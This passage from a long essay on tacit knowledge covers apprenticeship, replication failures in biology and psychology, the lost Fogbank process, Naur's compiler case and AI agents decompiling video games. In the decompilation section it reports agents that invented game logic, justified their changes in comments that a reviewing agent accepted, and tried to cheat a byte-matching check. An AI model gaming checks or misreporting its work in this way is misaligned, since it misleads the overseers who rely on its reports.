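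The tailors Lave had studied in Liberia are a clear example. Their apprentices began at the end of the production process, with ironing, buttons and hems. They learned to sew later and to cut cloth last. By then they had handled many finished garments and knew what the pieces had to become. This order also limited the harm from beginners' mistakes, because a badly sewn button is easier to fix than a badly cut piece of cloth.

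Lave and Wenger also describe apprenticeship that worked badly, using Hannah Meara Marshall's research on butchers in American supermarkets. A store would train a new apprentice for one job, usually running the machine that wrapped the meat. If he did it well, the manager had a reason to keep him there, and he might stay for years unless another apprentice came. Some meat departments placed the wrapping machine where apprentices could not watch the experienced butchers cutting. One apprentice was afraid to enter the back room because the men there knew so much about meat and he knew nothing. Trade school didn't make up for this, since it taught skills that supermarkets no longer used.

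Contact with experts is not enough for learning a skill. The butchers' apprentices worked in the same building as experts, but they also needed to see the skilled work and have a chance to do it. The visitors who saw only part of a laser had a similar problem. A coding agent might too, if it receives a series of small, isolated tasks and never sees the discussions in which a team decides how its system should work.

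Unlike a reader, an apprentice with proper access gets corrected on the mistakes she actually makes, including ones she would not have known to ask about. She also sees other people's mistakes, which written instructions usually leave out. Edwin Hutchins, whose research Lave and Wenger also use, studied US Navy navigation teams whose members shared a chart and a telephone circuit, so novices could hear errors and how their colleagues dealt with them.

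Finally, the apprentice has a stake in the outcome. She may spoil expensive material, lose her colleagues' respect or fail to become a full member of the trade. Lave and Wenger put great weight on membership because they see learning as part of becoming a certain kind of person. They describe particular trades in detail but don't compare matched groups who learned in other ways, so their evidence cannot show how much a stake adds to correction and observation. This matters for agents that practice in a codebase, because it is much easier to give them corrections and records of past mistakes than a stake such as a career.

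### Knowledge that belongs to a community

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins replaced his five kinds with three broader ones. Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten because of how people happen to relate to one another: they keep secrets, misjudge what others need to know, or haven't yet noticed what they are doing. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working there. The first four of the older kinds are roughly relational, and the fifth divides into somatic and collective.

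Collins uses cycling to distinguish somatic from collective knowledge. Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, and he sees no reason in principle why engineers could not build a machine to do it. Riding in traffic is collective, because the rider has to know what other people expect, when a driver's hesitation means "go ahead," and how these conventions differ between cities.

In the sapphire case, nearly all the knowledge that passed between the groups was relational, and someone could eventually have written much of it down. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use the laser's short lead to explain why such unwritten knowledge never runs out. By the time physicists understood the habit of keeping the lead short, researchers elsewhere were forming new habits that nobody had described.

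Collins and Thorne also contrast a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting has to suit the person and the occasion. The same words and gestures might seem hostile or like a joke somewhere else. No fixed list of movements could cover every suitable greeting, because what counts as suitable keeps changing.

Organizations have both relational and collective knowledge. The reason a program stores dates in an odd format is relational, because a colleague could explain it in a sentence. Knowing when a team would forgive someone for breaking its rule about approvals is closer to collective. Written rules can help, but someone still has to judge whether a given emergency is the kind for which people make exceptions.

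Collins and Thorne's best evidence for collective knowledge in science comes from an earlier study by Collins. He sent gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's radical paper, which argued that the standard type of interferometer could not detect the waves. One of them admired it as professional work, but they all chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations formed a closed circle, and the paper resembled older attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne say the physicists had learned to make this judgment mostly through conversation within a small group of experts.

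A program could look up some of these signs, such as the author's record or the pattern of citations. Deciding how much weight to give them would be harder. Physicists had also listened to some wild claims by Joseph Weber because he had earned their respect, and several knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein.

The philosopher Stephen Turner questions whether there is any collective knowledge to acquire. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he argues that nobody has explained how the same hidden knowledge could get into many different heads. He thinks people develop their own habits through experience and correction, and the habits become similar enough for them to work together. If Turner is right, a machine would need enough of the right experience and correction. It might still have to get these from people who work together, but it would not need to join their community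 in any deeper sense.

### Fluency without practice

Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their experiments or their mathematics. He learned to discuss their work at a level they respected. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to practice it. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

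Collins tested his fluency with an Imitation Game, in which a member of a group compares written answers from another member and from someone pretending to be one. The newsletter essay *faking versus making* describes how Collins and a physicist answered questions without looking anything up, while other physicists tried to tell them apart. Collins (2024) reports in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that he has passed such tests quite convincingly twice.

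Other people need this kind of fluency in their jobs. Cardiff University's *Publications* summarizes research by Rodrigo Ribeiro on three interpreters who had helped a Japanese steel company transfer technology to Brazil for more than 30 years. They had to be fluent in the language of steelmaking without being steelmakers. They also spent a lot of time near the work, which Ribeiro says makes the fluency easier to acquire. Collins and the physicist Gary Sanders make a similar argument about the directors of large scientific projects, who make technical decisions in fields where they have never done research.

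If language carries so much of what practitioners know, a machine that learns only from language might learn a surprising amount of it. In 2007 the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Collins understated the role of the body, and challenged him to show how an entity without one could become fluent in any language. Language models have since become fluent by training on text. This answers his challenge about fluency, though Selinger could reply that people with bodies wrote the text.

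### Can a language model be socialized?

Collins's main objection to language models is that they lack a restricted and orderly upbringing. Children first acquire spoken language and a sense of truth in a small family, where people call the same thing by the same name every day. School and specialist training build on this. A model starts much later in the process, with writing from every group at once, and its developers then use human feedback to correct the result. Collins imagines a newborn who could read and who got the whole internet instead of a family. He thinks that even this child, though fully conscious, would not form a stable picture of the world.

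Collins thinks neural networks come closer to socialization than any earlier AI, and that a system able to understand speech and recognize objects might one day acquire something like a childhood. An anonymous referee called his argument outdated before it was published, partly because a newer version of ChatGPT no longer made up books and attributed them to him. Collins replied that the referee had reported an improvement without explaining what caused it. His reply is fair if the aim is to understand intelligence, but a manager deciding whether to give an agent a job has more reason to care whether the improvement is real.

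Collins and Thorne tested their view with a variation on a well-known puzzle. A game show has a car behind one door and goats behind two others. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door then doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In the new version, a few survivors play the game after the apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models in the test still recommended switching. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

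The puzzle leaves out what the contestant wants. The models assumed the goal of the familiar version, just as an agent might assume that a request has its usual purpose. But the comparison with humans is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had just explained the original puzzle to the human respondents, which may have alerted them to a twist, and discarded four of the 14 replies, two for giving no explanation. The models are also old now.

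Collins and Thorne expected later models to answer the question correctly once people had written about it, and they would credit that writing, or corrections by the developers, rather than better reasoning. This is plausible for a published puzzle, but it means that success on this question could never count against their view. A fairer test would keep using new, unpublished questions.

They go further and say that models fail as soon as a question is truly new. Models' progress in mathematics is strong evidence against this as a general claim, and *faking versus making* acknowledges their impressive results there. The essay suggests that mathematics may be a special case, because new theorems can follow from what is already on the page. Collins and Thorne make a similar exception for what they call hypernormal sciences, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists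 of solving set puzzles. They name molecular biology as an example. The exception is reasonable as long as they say in advance which fields it covers. If they add a field whenever a machine succeeds in it, the theory explains nothing.

A second set of tests examined whether models had a specialist's background sense. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, involving a neutron star ten times as massive as the Sun and a black hole a thousand times as massive. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that the frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect such a pair. A physicist in the field would probably have objected at once. However, the researchers had asked for an article, not a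 judgment on whether the discovery was possible, so some models may have followed the instruction too closely.

An agent's failure to object is a problem when people rely on it to notice what they forgot to say. In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), Collins, Thorne and two colleagues classify 13 kinds of failure, which they trace mainly to where models get their information. One idea is the "response imperative," which Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes as a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis. People learn at school and at work when it is acceptable to say that they don't know. The disagreement between Collins and Turner applies here too, since a model might need a similar upbringing to learn this, or only suitable training.

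Céline Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. Davies defines it as rules that a system represents implicitly and that causally affect its behavior. This doesn't contradict Collins, who defines tacit knowledge by how people pass it on. A model could have such rules and still lack a team's understanding of when to break them.

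The tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues is a more practical challenge, because it suggests that models can learn from records of how experts talk. But those experts were talking to children. The talk that Collins and Thorne consider important is between experts, and models are not present for it and experts rarely record it.

Speech technology could change this. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a community of gravitational-wave physicists so it could learn from their conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. They warn that unrestricted listening would be dangerous, because scientists control whose voices count, whereas a model might absorb everything. They also think the model would lack a general apprenticeship in physics, though Collins passed the Imitation Game without one.

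## Failed replications in biology and psychology: was unwritten knowledge to blame?

The laser builders and the sapphire physicists eventually succeeded, so they knew there had been something to learn. In biology and psychology, a team that fails at first to repeat a published result often never succeeds. The paper may have left out a step that matters, or the result may have been false, so the team doesn't know whether to keep trying.

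### A year spent on how to shake a flask

Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley, California, and Kornelia Polyak's in Boston both study breast cancer. For a joint project, each had to break human breast tissue down into single cells, label the cells with fluorescent antibodies and sort them by machine using a technique called FACS. The laboratories thought they were using the same method, but their machines showed different mixtures of cells. Hines, Su and colleagues describe the discrepancy in *Sorting Out the FACS* (2014).

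Both groups were experienced and wanted their results to agree, but they needed more than a year to find the cause. They found it when scientists from the two laboratories worked side by side on the same tissue. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously to separate the cells, while the other rocked it gently for much longer.

Either group could have described its stirring or rocking in half a sentence, but neither suspected that it mattered. Collins calls this unrecognized knowledge. As with the exchange visits between Moscow and Glasgow, people had to watch each other work. But here neither group was the expert, since each had a method that worked in its own laboratory. The problem appeared only when they compared results.

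Others have had similar trouble with mouse tissue. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* (2016) compares several published ways of extracting cells from this tissue. A slow overnight method gave consistent results, while the fast ones produced many unwanted cells. The researchers concluded only that it is hard to get good results from the fast methods "without knowing every bit of details from the original authors," not that these methods don't work.

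### When did the worm die?

Gordon Lithgow, who studies aging at the Buck Institute in California, reported in 2000 that antioxidants extended roundworms' lives by 44%. According to Cosmos' *Roundworms test our progress on anti ageing*, he later admitted that results nobody could reproduce had traumatized him. In a Buck Institute press release, he suggested that many of the earlier laboratories had used different worm strains and methods.

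Since 2013, Lithgow, Monica Driscoll at Rutgers and Patrick Phillips at the University of Oregon have run a US government program that tests whether various compounds make worms live longer. The worms, from the genus *Caenorhabditis*, normally live about three weeks. The experiment sounds easy. Researchers put worms on plates with food and the compound, and regularly check which are still alive.

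At first the three laboratories got different lifespans. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program* (Driscoll, Sedore and colleagues, 2025) describes what they had to standardize. The laboratories had to agree on when a worm counted as dead, and decided that any response to a prod with a platinum wire meant it was alive. They also found slight differences in how they recorded the day of death. They started buying agar, the jelly the worms live on, from the same production lots, and matched their incubators and sterilization methods.

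The program spent nearly two years working to make its results reproducible. The University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast* quotes a 2017 *Nature* comment in which the three lab heads describe more than a year of running pilot experiments and discussing methods "in excruciating detail." Scientists at the three sites still talk every week to keep their procedures the same.

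Most of these differences were in convention more than skill. It hardly matters which day a laboratory records for a death, as long as the others follow the same rule. Each laboratory was consistent with itself, so none could easily have noticed the problem alone. Software teams run into this too, when two programs count days differently and each passes its own tests.

The effort worked. Differences between the laboratories now account for about 2% of the variation in the worms' lifespans. Genetic differences account for 25%, and differences between individual worms account for most of the rest. But about 15% comes from differences between repeats of an experiment in the same laboratory, and Driscoll and colleagues don't know what causes them. They mention atmospheric pressure, light, and the small temperature changes when somebody opens an incubator as possible causes.

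A failed replication need not mean that anyone lacked a skill or made a false claim. A laboratory that tries somebody else's experiment once and gets a different result might also have got a different result by repeating its own. *Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (2017), which reports the program's first results, found the same pattern of high agreement between sites and relatively low agreement between individual trials.

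### A systematic attempt with 193 cancer experiments

Cases in which people found the missing step cannot show how often a missing step causes a failure, because laboratories that never find one have less to publish. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, chose its experiments before anyone knew which would be difficult. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers.

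The researchers could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone. Even the best descriptions lacked details such as catalog numbers for materials or how densely the cells were growing. In the worst cases, the paper did not give the number of cells injected into each mouse or the days when researchers took measurements.

Most of this was ordinary information that somebody could have written down, and much of it was probably in a notebook, so the project wrote to the original authors. For 41% of the experiments, they were very or extremely helpful. One author contacted former colleagues who had moved to other institutions, and sent more detail than the project had requested. For 32%, the authors were no help or never replied, and some questioned the value of replication and declined to assist. Some authors in between answered most questions but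 replied to a request for specific details with "a standard procedure was used," which helps only someone who already knows the procedure.

Authors tended to be less helpful when the project asked for more, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), so the amount of work probably explains only a little of the difference in how helpful they were.

The researchers still had difficulties after getting answers. Each experiment began with a detailed protocol that independent experts had reviewed, and often with the original materials. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments that the project started needed changes, and the researchers could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51.

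In one of the successful cases, the researchers had to track cancer in mice by the light the tumor cells gave off. The mice became ill on schedule, but the researchers could not detect any light. They selected brighter cells, ran a small pilot study to find a new timetable, and completed the experiment. In another case, at least 80% of the cells had to take up a particular gene before the main experiment could begin. The researchers obtained new cells and tried the original authors' suggestions, but never reached that level and eventually stopped.

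That second failure was not evidence against the original claim, because the researchers never tested it. The failure might raise doubts about whether the original team could have done what it reported, but a missing detail could also explain it. Errington and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The 50 completed experiments provide more evidence about the claims themselves. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the original paper had found a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. If the original findings had been accurate, about 87% of the replications should have found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but only 43% did.

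Neither the sharing of materials nor the quality of the original authors' explanations was clearly associated with successful replication. If missing knowledge were the main reason for these disappointing results, replications with more help should have done better, so this is useful but not decisive evidence against that explanation. The sample was modest, and experiments that failed for lack of help may never have been included in the comparison. Errington and colleagues say only that these factors did not account for much of the variation in their sample.

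### An explanation that fits every failure

Shortly before the Berkeley and Boston laboratories published their story, Bissell (2013) warned about the project's basic idea in *The risk of the replication drive*. She argued that people who repeat an experiment may lack skills that the original team worked hard to acquire. She also described a collaborator whose group could not convincingly reproduce even its own data when it used cells from a cell bank. If an experienced group can fail to repeat its own experiment, another group's failure is weak evidence that the experiment was wrong.

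Bissell's argument had merit, and her own laboratory's experience soon supported it. But a scientist whose finding is false can make the same argument. Whenever a replication fails, the original author can say that the other team lacked some unwritten skill, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the only accepted sign of competence is getting the original result, no failure can count against the finding, which is a version of the experimenters' regress.

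Blaming a failed replication on missing unwritten knowledge was less risky with lasers, because a working beam was good evidence of skill. In a small experiment on mice or students, chance can easily produce a positive result, and journals are more likely to publish a positive result than a negative one. The original team's success is then poor evidence of special skill. Blinding and randomization make false positives less likely, but none of the 15 original animal experiments that Errington and colleagues examined in their comparison of results reported blinding, and only one reported randomization.

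People can also use the excuse without meaning to deceive. One of the cancer replications tested whether a type of drug was especially effective against Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer. The project could not get all the original cell lines, so it proposed others from the same disease. Expert reviewers read the plan before the experiment and raised no concerns about the substitution. When the replication failed to find a significant effect, the reviewers of the final report said the different cell lines were a likely reason. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although it was the same as in the original study.

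The reviewers may have been right about the cell lines. *Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) notes that no two experiments are the same in every respect, so it is hard to say what counts as repeating a method. But after a failure, any difference can look important. The project reported the reviewers' suggestions as ideas for further tests, and refused to treat them as grounds for labeling its result "inconclusive".

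### Asking the experts first

Psychologists tested this excuse directly. In an earlier project, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, researchers had repeated published studies and often failed to get the original results. The original authors had expressed concerns beforehand about the design of ten of these replications, and only one of the ten produced a statistically significant effect. Critics, including the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, said the replications failed because the replicators had not followed expert advice and had used samples that were too small.

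In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested the critics' objection. They revised the ten protocols and submitted them to formal expert review before collecting new data. They then ran both the old and revised protocols for every study, in several laboratories and with much larger samples.

Running both protocols made the result much easier to interpret, because a success with only the revised versions could have come from either the experts' corrections or the larger samples. If the corrections mattered, the revised protocols should have done better than the old ones. If the earlier samples had been too small, both protocols should have produced the effects.

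The revised protocols addressed objections that the experts had raised in advance, but overall they reproduced the original effects no better than the old protocols did. Effects under both were typically close to zero and far smaller than those in the original papers. For these studies, the most likely explanation is that the original papers had greatly overstated the effects.

This is strong evidence against the version of the excuse in which replicators ignored something experts could have told them. It is weaker evidence about knowledge the experts could not express, because a review can only add what reviewers can write down. However, many psychology experiments consist mainly of instructions, questions and tasks on a screen, so manual skill is less likely to matter than it is in preparing tissue or clamping a crystal. Ten studies cannot settle the question for psychology as a whole,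 let alone for cancer biology.

### How to tell a missing step from a false result

The most convincing way to show that a step was missing is to change it and see whether the result changes. The worm program did this by accident when its laboratories switched to automated scanners. The dye thioflavin T had reliably lengthened worms' lives when people checked them by hand, but the effect disappeared on the scanners. The dye is sensitive to light, and the worms lived longer again once the researchers added a filter that blocked blue light.

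The filter let others test the claim that the scanners had interfered, which might otherwise reasonably have sounded like an excuse. The program saw the same pattern with another compound, alpha-ketoglutarate, which worked when tested by hand but failed on the scanners. Nobody has found out why in that case, so it is still unclear what condition the effect depends on.

When laboratories get different results, swapping people or materials can narrow down the cause before anyone has a specific explanation to test. Two university laboratories got different results with MCF-7, a widely used line of breast cancer cells, although both had cells from the same frozen batch. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* reports that the differences remained when one person grew both sets of cells in one laboratory. One set multiplied when exposed to estrogen and the other did not, so the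 cause had to be in the cells rather than in anyone's technique.

The claim that a result depends on unwritten skill is also more believable if newcomers can learn to get the result than if nobody else can, even with training. HMS LINCS, a research center at Harvard Medical School, describes a study in which five centers measured how sensitive cells were to various drugs. All five received identical cells, drugs and growth medium, but some of their measurements differed by a factor of up to 200. After the researchers tracked down sources of the variation and improved their procedures, technicians who had never seen the protocol learned it and matched results from two years earlier.

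Experts can show that they have a skill without being able to explain it. The physicists who copied short leads could not have said why their lasers worked, but the lasers did work. An experimenter who cannot name the missing step can still try to repeat her result, with a large enough sample and with colleagues who don't know which animals received the treatment. If she succeeds repeatedly where others fail, they can probably learn something from her. If she fails too, appealing to tacit knowledge does little to support her result.

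When experts raise a concern before they see the data, they are making a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. If they raise it afterwards, it may still be a good idea, but it needs a new test. The same applies when a maintainer rejects a coding agent's change because the agent "doesn't understand how we do things here". The maintainer may have noticed a real unwritten constraint, or may just dislike the change. Software teams could make it easier to tell which by asking reviewers to name their requirements before they see the code, although reviewers will not think of everything.

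### Novices in a real laboratory

All these studies involved trained researchers, who already shared most of what they needed to know. Novices lack that background, but language models can now give them a great deal of written knowledge on request. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much novices could do with that knowledge, partly because of fears that AI could help untrained people misuse biology.

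The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols and no instruction in using the equipment. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A random half could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest could use the internet but no language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

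The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

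The models seemed to help somewhat. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from a moderate disadvantage (0.74) to a large benefit (2.62).

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some things better than text, such as what healthy cells look like, which would make this ostensive knowledge in Collins's scheme. They also suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. During the study, people with access to the models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

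But tacit knowledge was not always the obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the participants without language models managed it, as did 69% of those with them. One of the harder tasks depended heavily on choosing the right materials and analyzing genetic sequences. The models often gave wrong answers on that task, so some of what those participants lacked was explicit information.

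The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants got GPT-5, the last major release during the study, only about two weeks before it ended. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems for biology that make fewer mistakes with sequences and protocols. The result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models. The trial also had no group with a human teacher, so we can't tell how many more novices would have succeeded with an experienced colleague working beside them.

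## Rebuilding work after its makers have left

The novices in that trial had plenty of written information but nobody to show them the work. An organization can end up in a similar position when the people who made its products retire or change jobs, leaving their successors with the products and whatever papers survive. These are sometimes nearly enough to rebuild the work, but not always, as people found with a warhead material, a compiler, several video games and the longest proof in mathematics.

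### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. The US government made Fogbank in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000 it decided to resume production so that it could refurbish the aging warheads. By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, had lost virtually all its knowledge of how to make the material, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory article summarized in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed* quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as explaining that the NNSA "had kept few records of the process" and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

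The NNSA knew about the problem and had a sensible plan. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency meant to build a new plant early, practice in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did not use the pilot plant as planned or develop a substitute until late. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and spent $69 million dealing with Fogbank's production problems.

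Los Alamos published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in 2009. The staff had tried to make the new plant equivalent to the old one, but the material it produced was not good enough. With a deadline approaching, they changed several parts of the process at once. The material improved, but nobody knew which change had helped. They later found that the old process had for years depended on something its own makers had not known about.

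In Collins's terms this was unrecognized knowledge, like the short lead in the laser, so neither better records nor interviews with retired engineers could have revealed it. The original staff had preserved it only by doing everything the same way, which ended when the plant closed. The new staff not only recovered what the organization had lost but came to understand this part of the process better than their predecessors had.

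Success was also harder to confirm than it had been with the laser. The NNSA has to certify refurbished warheads without underground nuclear tests, so it couldn't try out a complete weapon and had to rely on indirect evidence, including how the new material compared with the old. In a reply to the GAO's findings, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product." People who can't test the whole product have a strong reason to copy the original closely, including features that may not matter, because they can't safely find out which ones do.

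People disagreed about how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. The NNSA replied that anyone who starts making a complex material should expect such difficulties, and that retirements had made them worse. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management mattered at least as much. The disagreement mattered politically because some people cited the lost expertise as a reason to design new warheads. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* used the Los Alamos article to counter that the government had only needed to give Fogbank some priority.

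These explanations are more compatible than they sound. The NNSA had to find the missing detail by experiment, and the pilot plant was the obvious place to do it, but bad management made the lost knowledge much more expensive to replace.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing nuclear weapons takes both published physics and judgment that people acquire through practice and pass on in person. In their view, if designers stopped working and left no successors, the weapons would to some extent be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them. Very few people may hold that judgment. Fialka, in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, mentions a retired designer, John Richter, who could claim 42 tested warheads when China had tested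 45. Fogbank fits the argument about reinvention, but it is only one material, and the staff who reinvented it had a large budget and examples of the finished product.

### A compiler with full documentation

The makers of Fogbank had left poor records and were mostly gone, but Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, described a case in which the records were excellent and the makers were still available. In *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), a team called group A has written a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Another team, group B, needs a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer, and decides to build on group A's work. Group A supplies the full annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

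Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation "discussed at length." Instead, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A noticed the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

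Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but so many additions of different kinds had piled up around it that it was no longer useful.

Naur concluded that a program's authors have what he called a theory of it. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. Naur lists three things that programmers with the theory can do and that the program's text and documentation cannot do for them:

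1. They can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, including which aspects of that world it leaves out.
2. They can explain why each part of the program is the way it is.
3. When somebody wants the program to do something new, they can see how the request resembles what the program already does, and so find a good way to add it.

The developer who added the course_name field could presumably do all three. She would know which courses the field covers and why she stored the name separately from the course code. If the school started teaching in two languages, she would see whether the field could hold a second name or whether the program already had a better place for translations.

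Naur thought the third ability was especially hard to write down, because it depends on noticing similarities. People can see that two faces are alike without being able to state the criteria, and he argued that programmers recognize similar requests in the same way. This was a good argument against expecting rules to capture the ability. It is weaker against language models, which also pick up similarities that nobody has defined for them.

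He thought a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He considered it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and thought a new team would often do better to discard the old code and solve the problem again from scratch. He recommended that new programmers work closely with people who already have the theory, much as the Glasgow physicists worked with Checkhov.

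The case does not prove so strong a claim. It is one story, and the people who judged group B's proposals had created the design those proposals would have changed. Nobody compared what the two approaches would have cost. Group B also ended up with a working compiler.

Group B's members were highly motivated, and the documentation described the facilities they needed, but they did not see that those facilities applied to their own problem. A review by somebody who knew the design helped and took very little of that person's time, whereas more documentation probably would not have helped.

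Testing would not have helped much either. A badly patched compiler can still translate every program correctly, so the harm appears only later, when changes take longer than they should. A coding agent that adds a feature in the wrong part of a program can do the same kind of damage and still pass every test.

### Rebuilding games from the finished program

Compilers also make old video games hard to rebuild. Programmers write source code with comments and meaningful names, and the compiler turns it into machine code, which computers can run but people can barely read. The compiler discards the comments, and the finished game often lacks most of the names. Players get only the machine code, so anyone who wants to repair the game or move it to a new machine has to decompile it, which means writing source code that could have produced it.

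Hobbyists often aim for a matching decompilation, and FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) explains how they produce one. They first identify the compiler and settings that the original developers used. Then they split the game into functions, small units of code that each do one job, and write new source code for one function at a time. They compile each function, compare the result with the original, and revise the code until every byte matches, so nobody has to judge whether an attempt is close enough.

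Volunteers used to need years to decompile a medium-sized game. On October 15, 2026, decomp.dev, a site that had tracked such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community around them. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, wrote that AI can greatly speed up the work "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews" (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, many of the recent successes built on five or six years of work by volunteers, and AI mostly finished the last part, where such projects used to stall. The agents in those cases had much more to work from than the finished game.

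*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents rebuilt a 2009 shooter game. The agents worked without a matching check for the first month, so the project gives some idea of how much the check contributes. Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. In four weeks they got through about 80% of the game. It started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and the new source code was very readable. Heumann and his collaborators took this as evidence that the agents were doing well.

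They were wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts they considered unnecessary. They had also changed how the game looked up its settings, which made lookups orders of magnitude slower.

The reviewing agent had approved much of this, partly because nobody had defined what counted as correct. The team wanted a faithful copy but also wanted bug fixes and a version that would run on other systems, so a difference from the original could be either a mistake or an improvement. The other agents had also written comments justifying their changes, and the reviewer accepted the comments without comparing the code with the original game.

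Heumann's team then postponed the improvements and added an automatic check so the agents could see whether a function matched the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, which identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, the new code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The project shows that people can badly misjudge rebuilt code if they go by how it reads and whether it runs. We can't tell exactly how much the check helped, because this was a single project and the team used a changing mix of models.

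The remaining functions may still work even though they don't match, because two pieces of source code can do the same thing and compile into different instructions. A match is much harder to get by accident than a mismatch. Similarly, in the sapphire experiments, a high reading of Q was harder to get by accident than a low one.

The check also worked only because the team had stopped trying to improve the game. The original shows everything a copy should do, but not how a version with fewer bugs should behave. TechSpot suggests that companies could use the same method wherever they can compare old and new output, such as with the programs banks run overnight. A bank could check a copy of its old program this way, but banks usually replace a program because they want something to change.

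### Checking the longest proof in mathematics

The proof that Axiom Math's agents rebuilt in October 2026 concerns groups, which are collections of transformations. For example, a cube can be rotated in 24 ways that leave it looking the same. Doing any two of these rotations in a row gives the same result as one of the 24, and every rotation can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions known as sporadic groups.

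About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 2015 Scientific American described a 350-page overview by four specialists as the short version. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that experts announced the proof was finished in 1983, but it had a gap that took another 1,221 pages to fill, and those pages did not appear until 2004.

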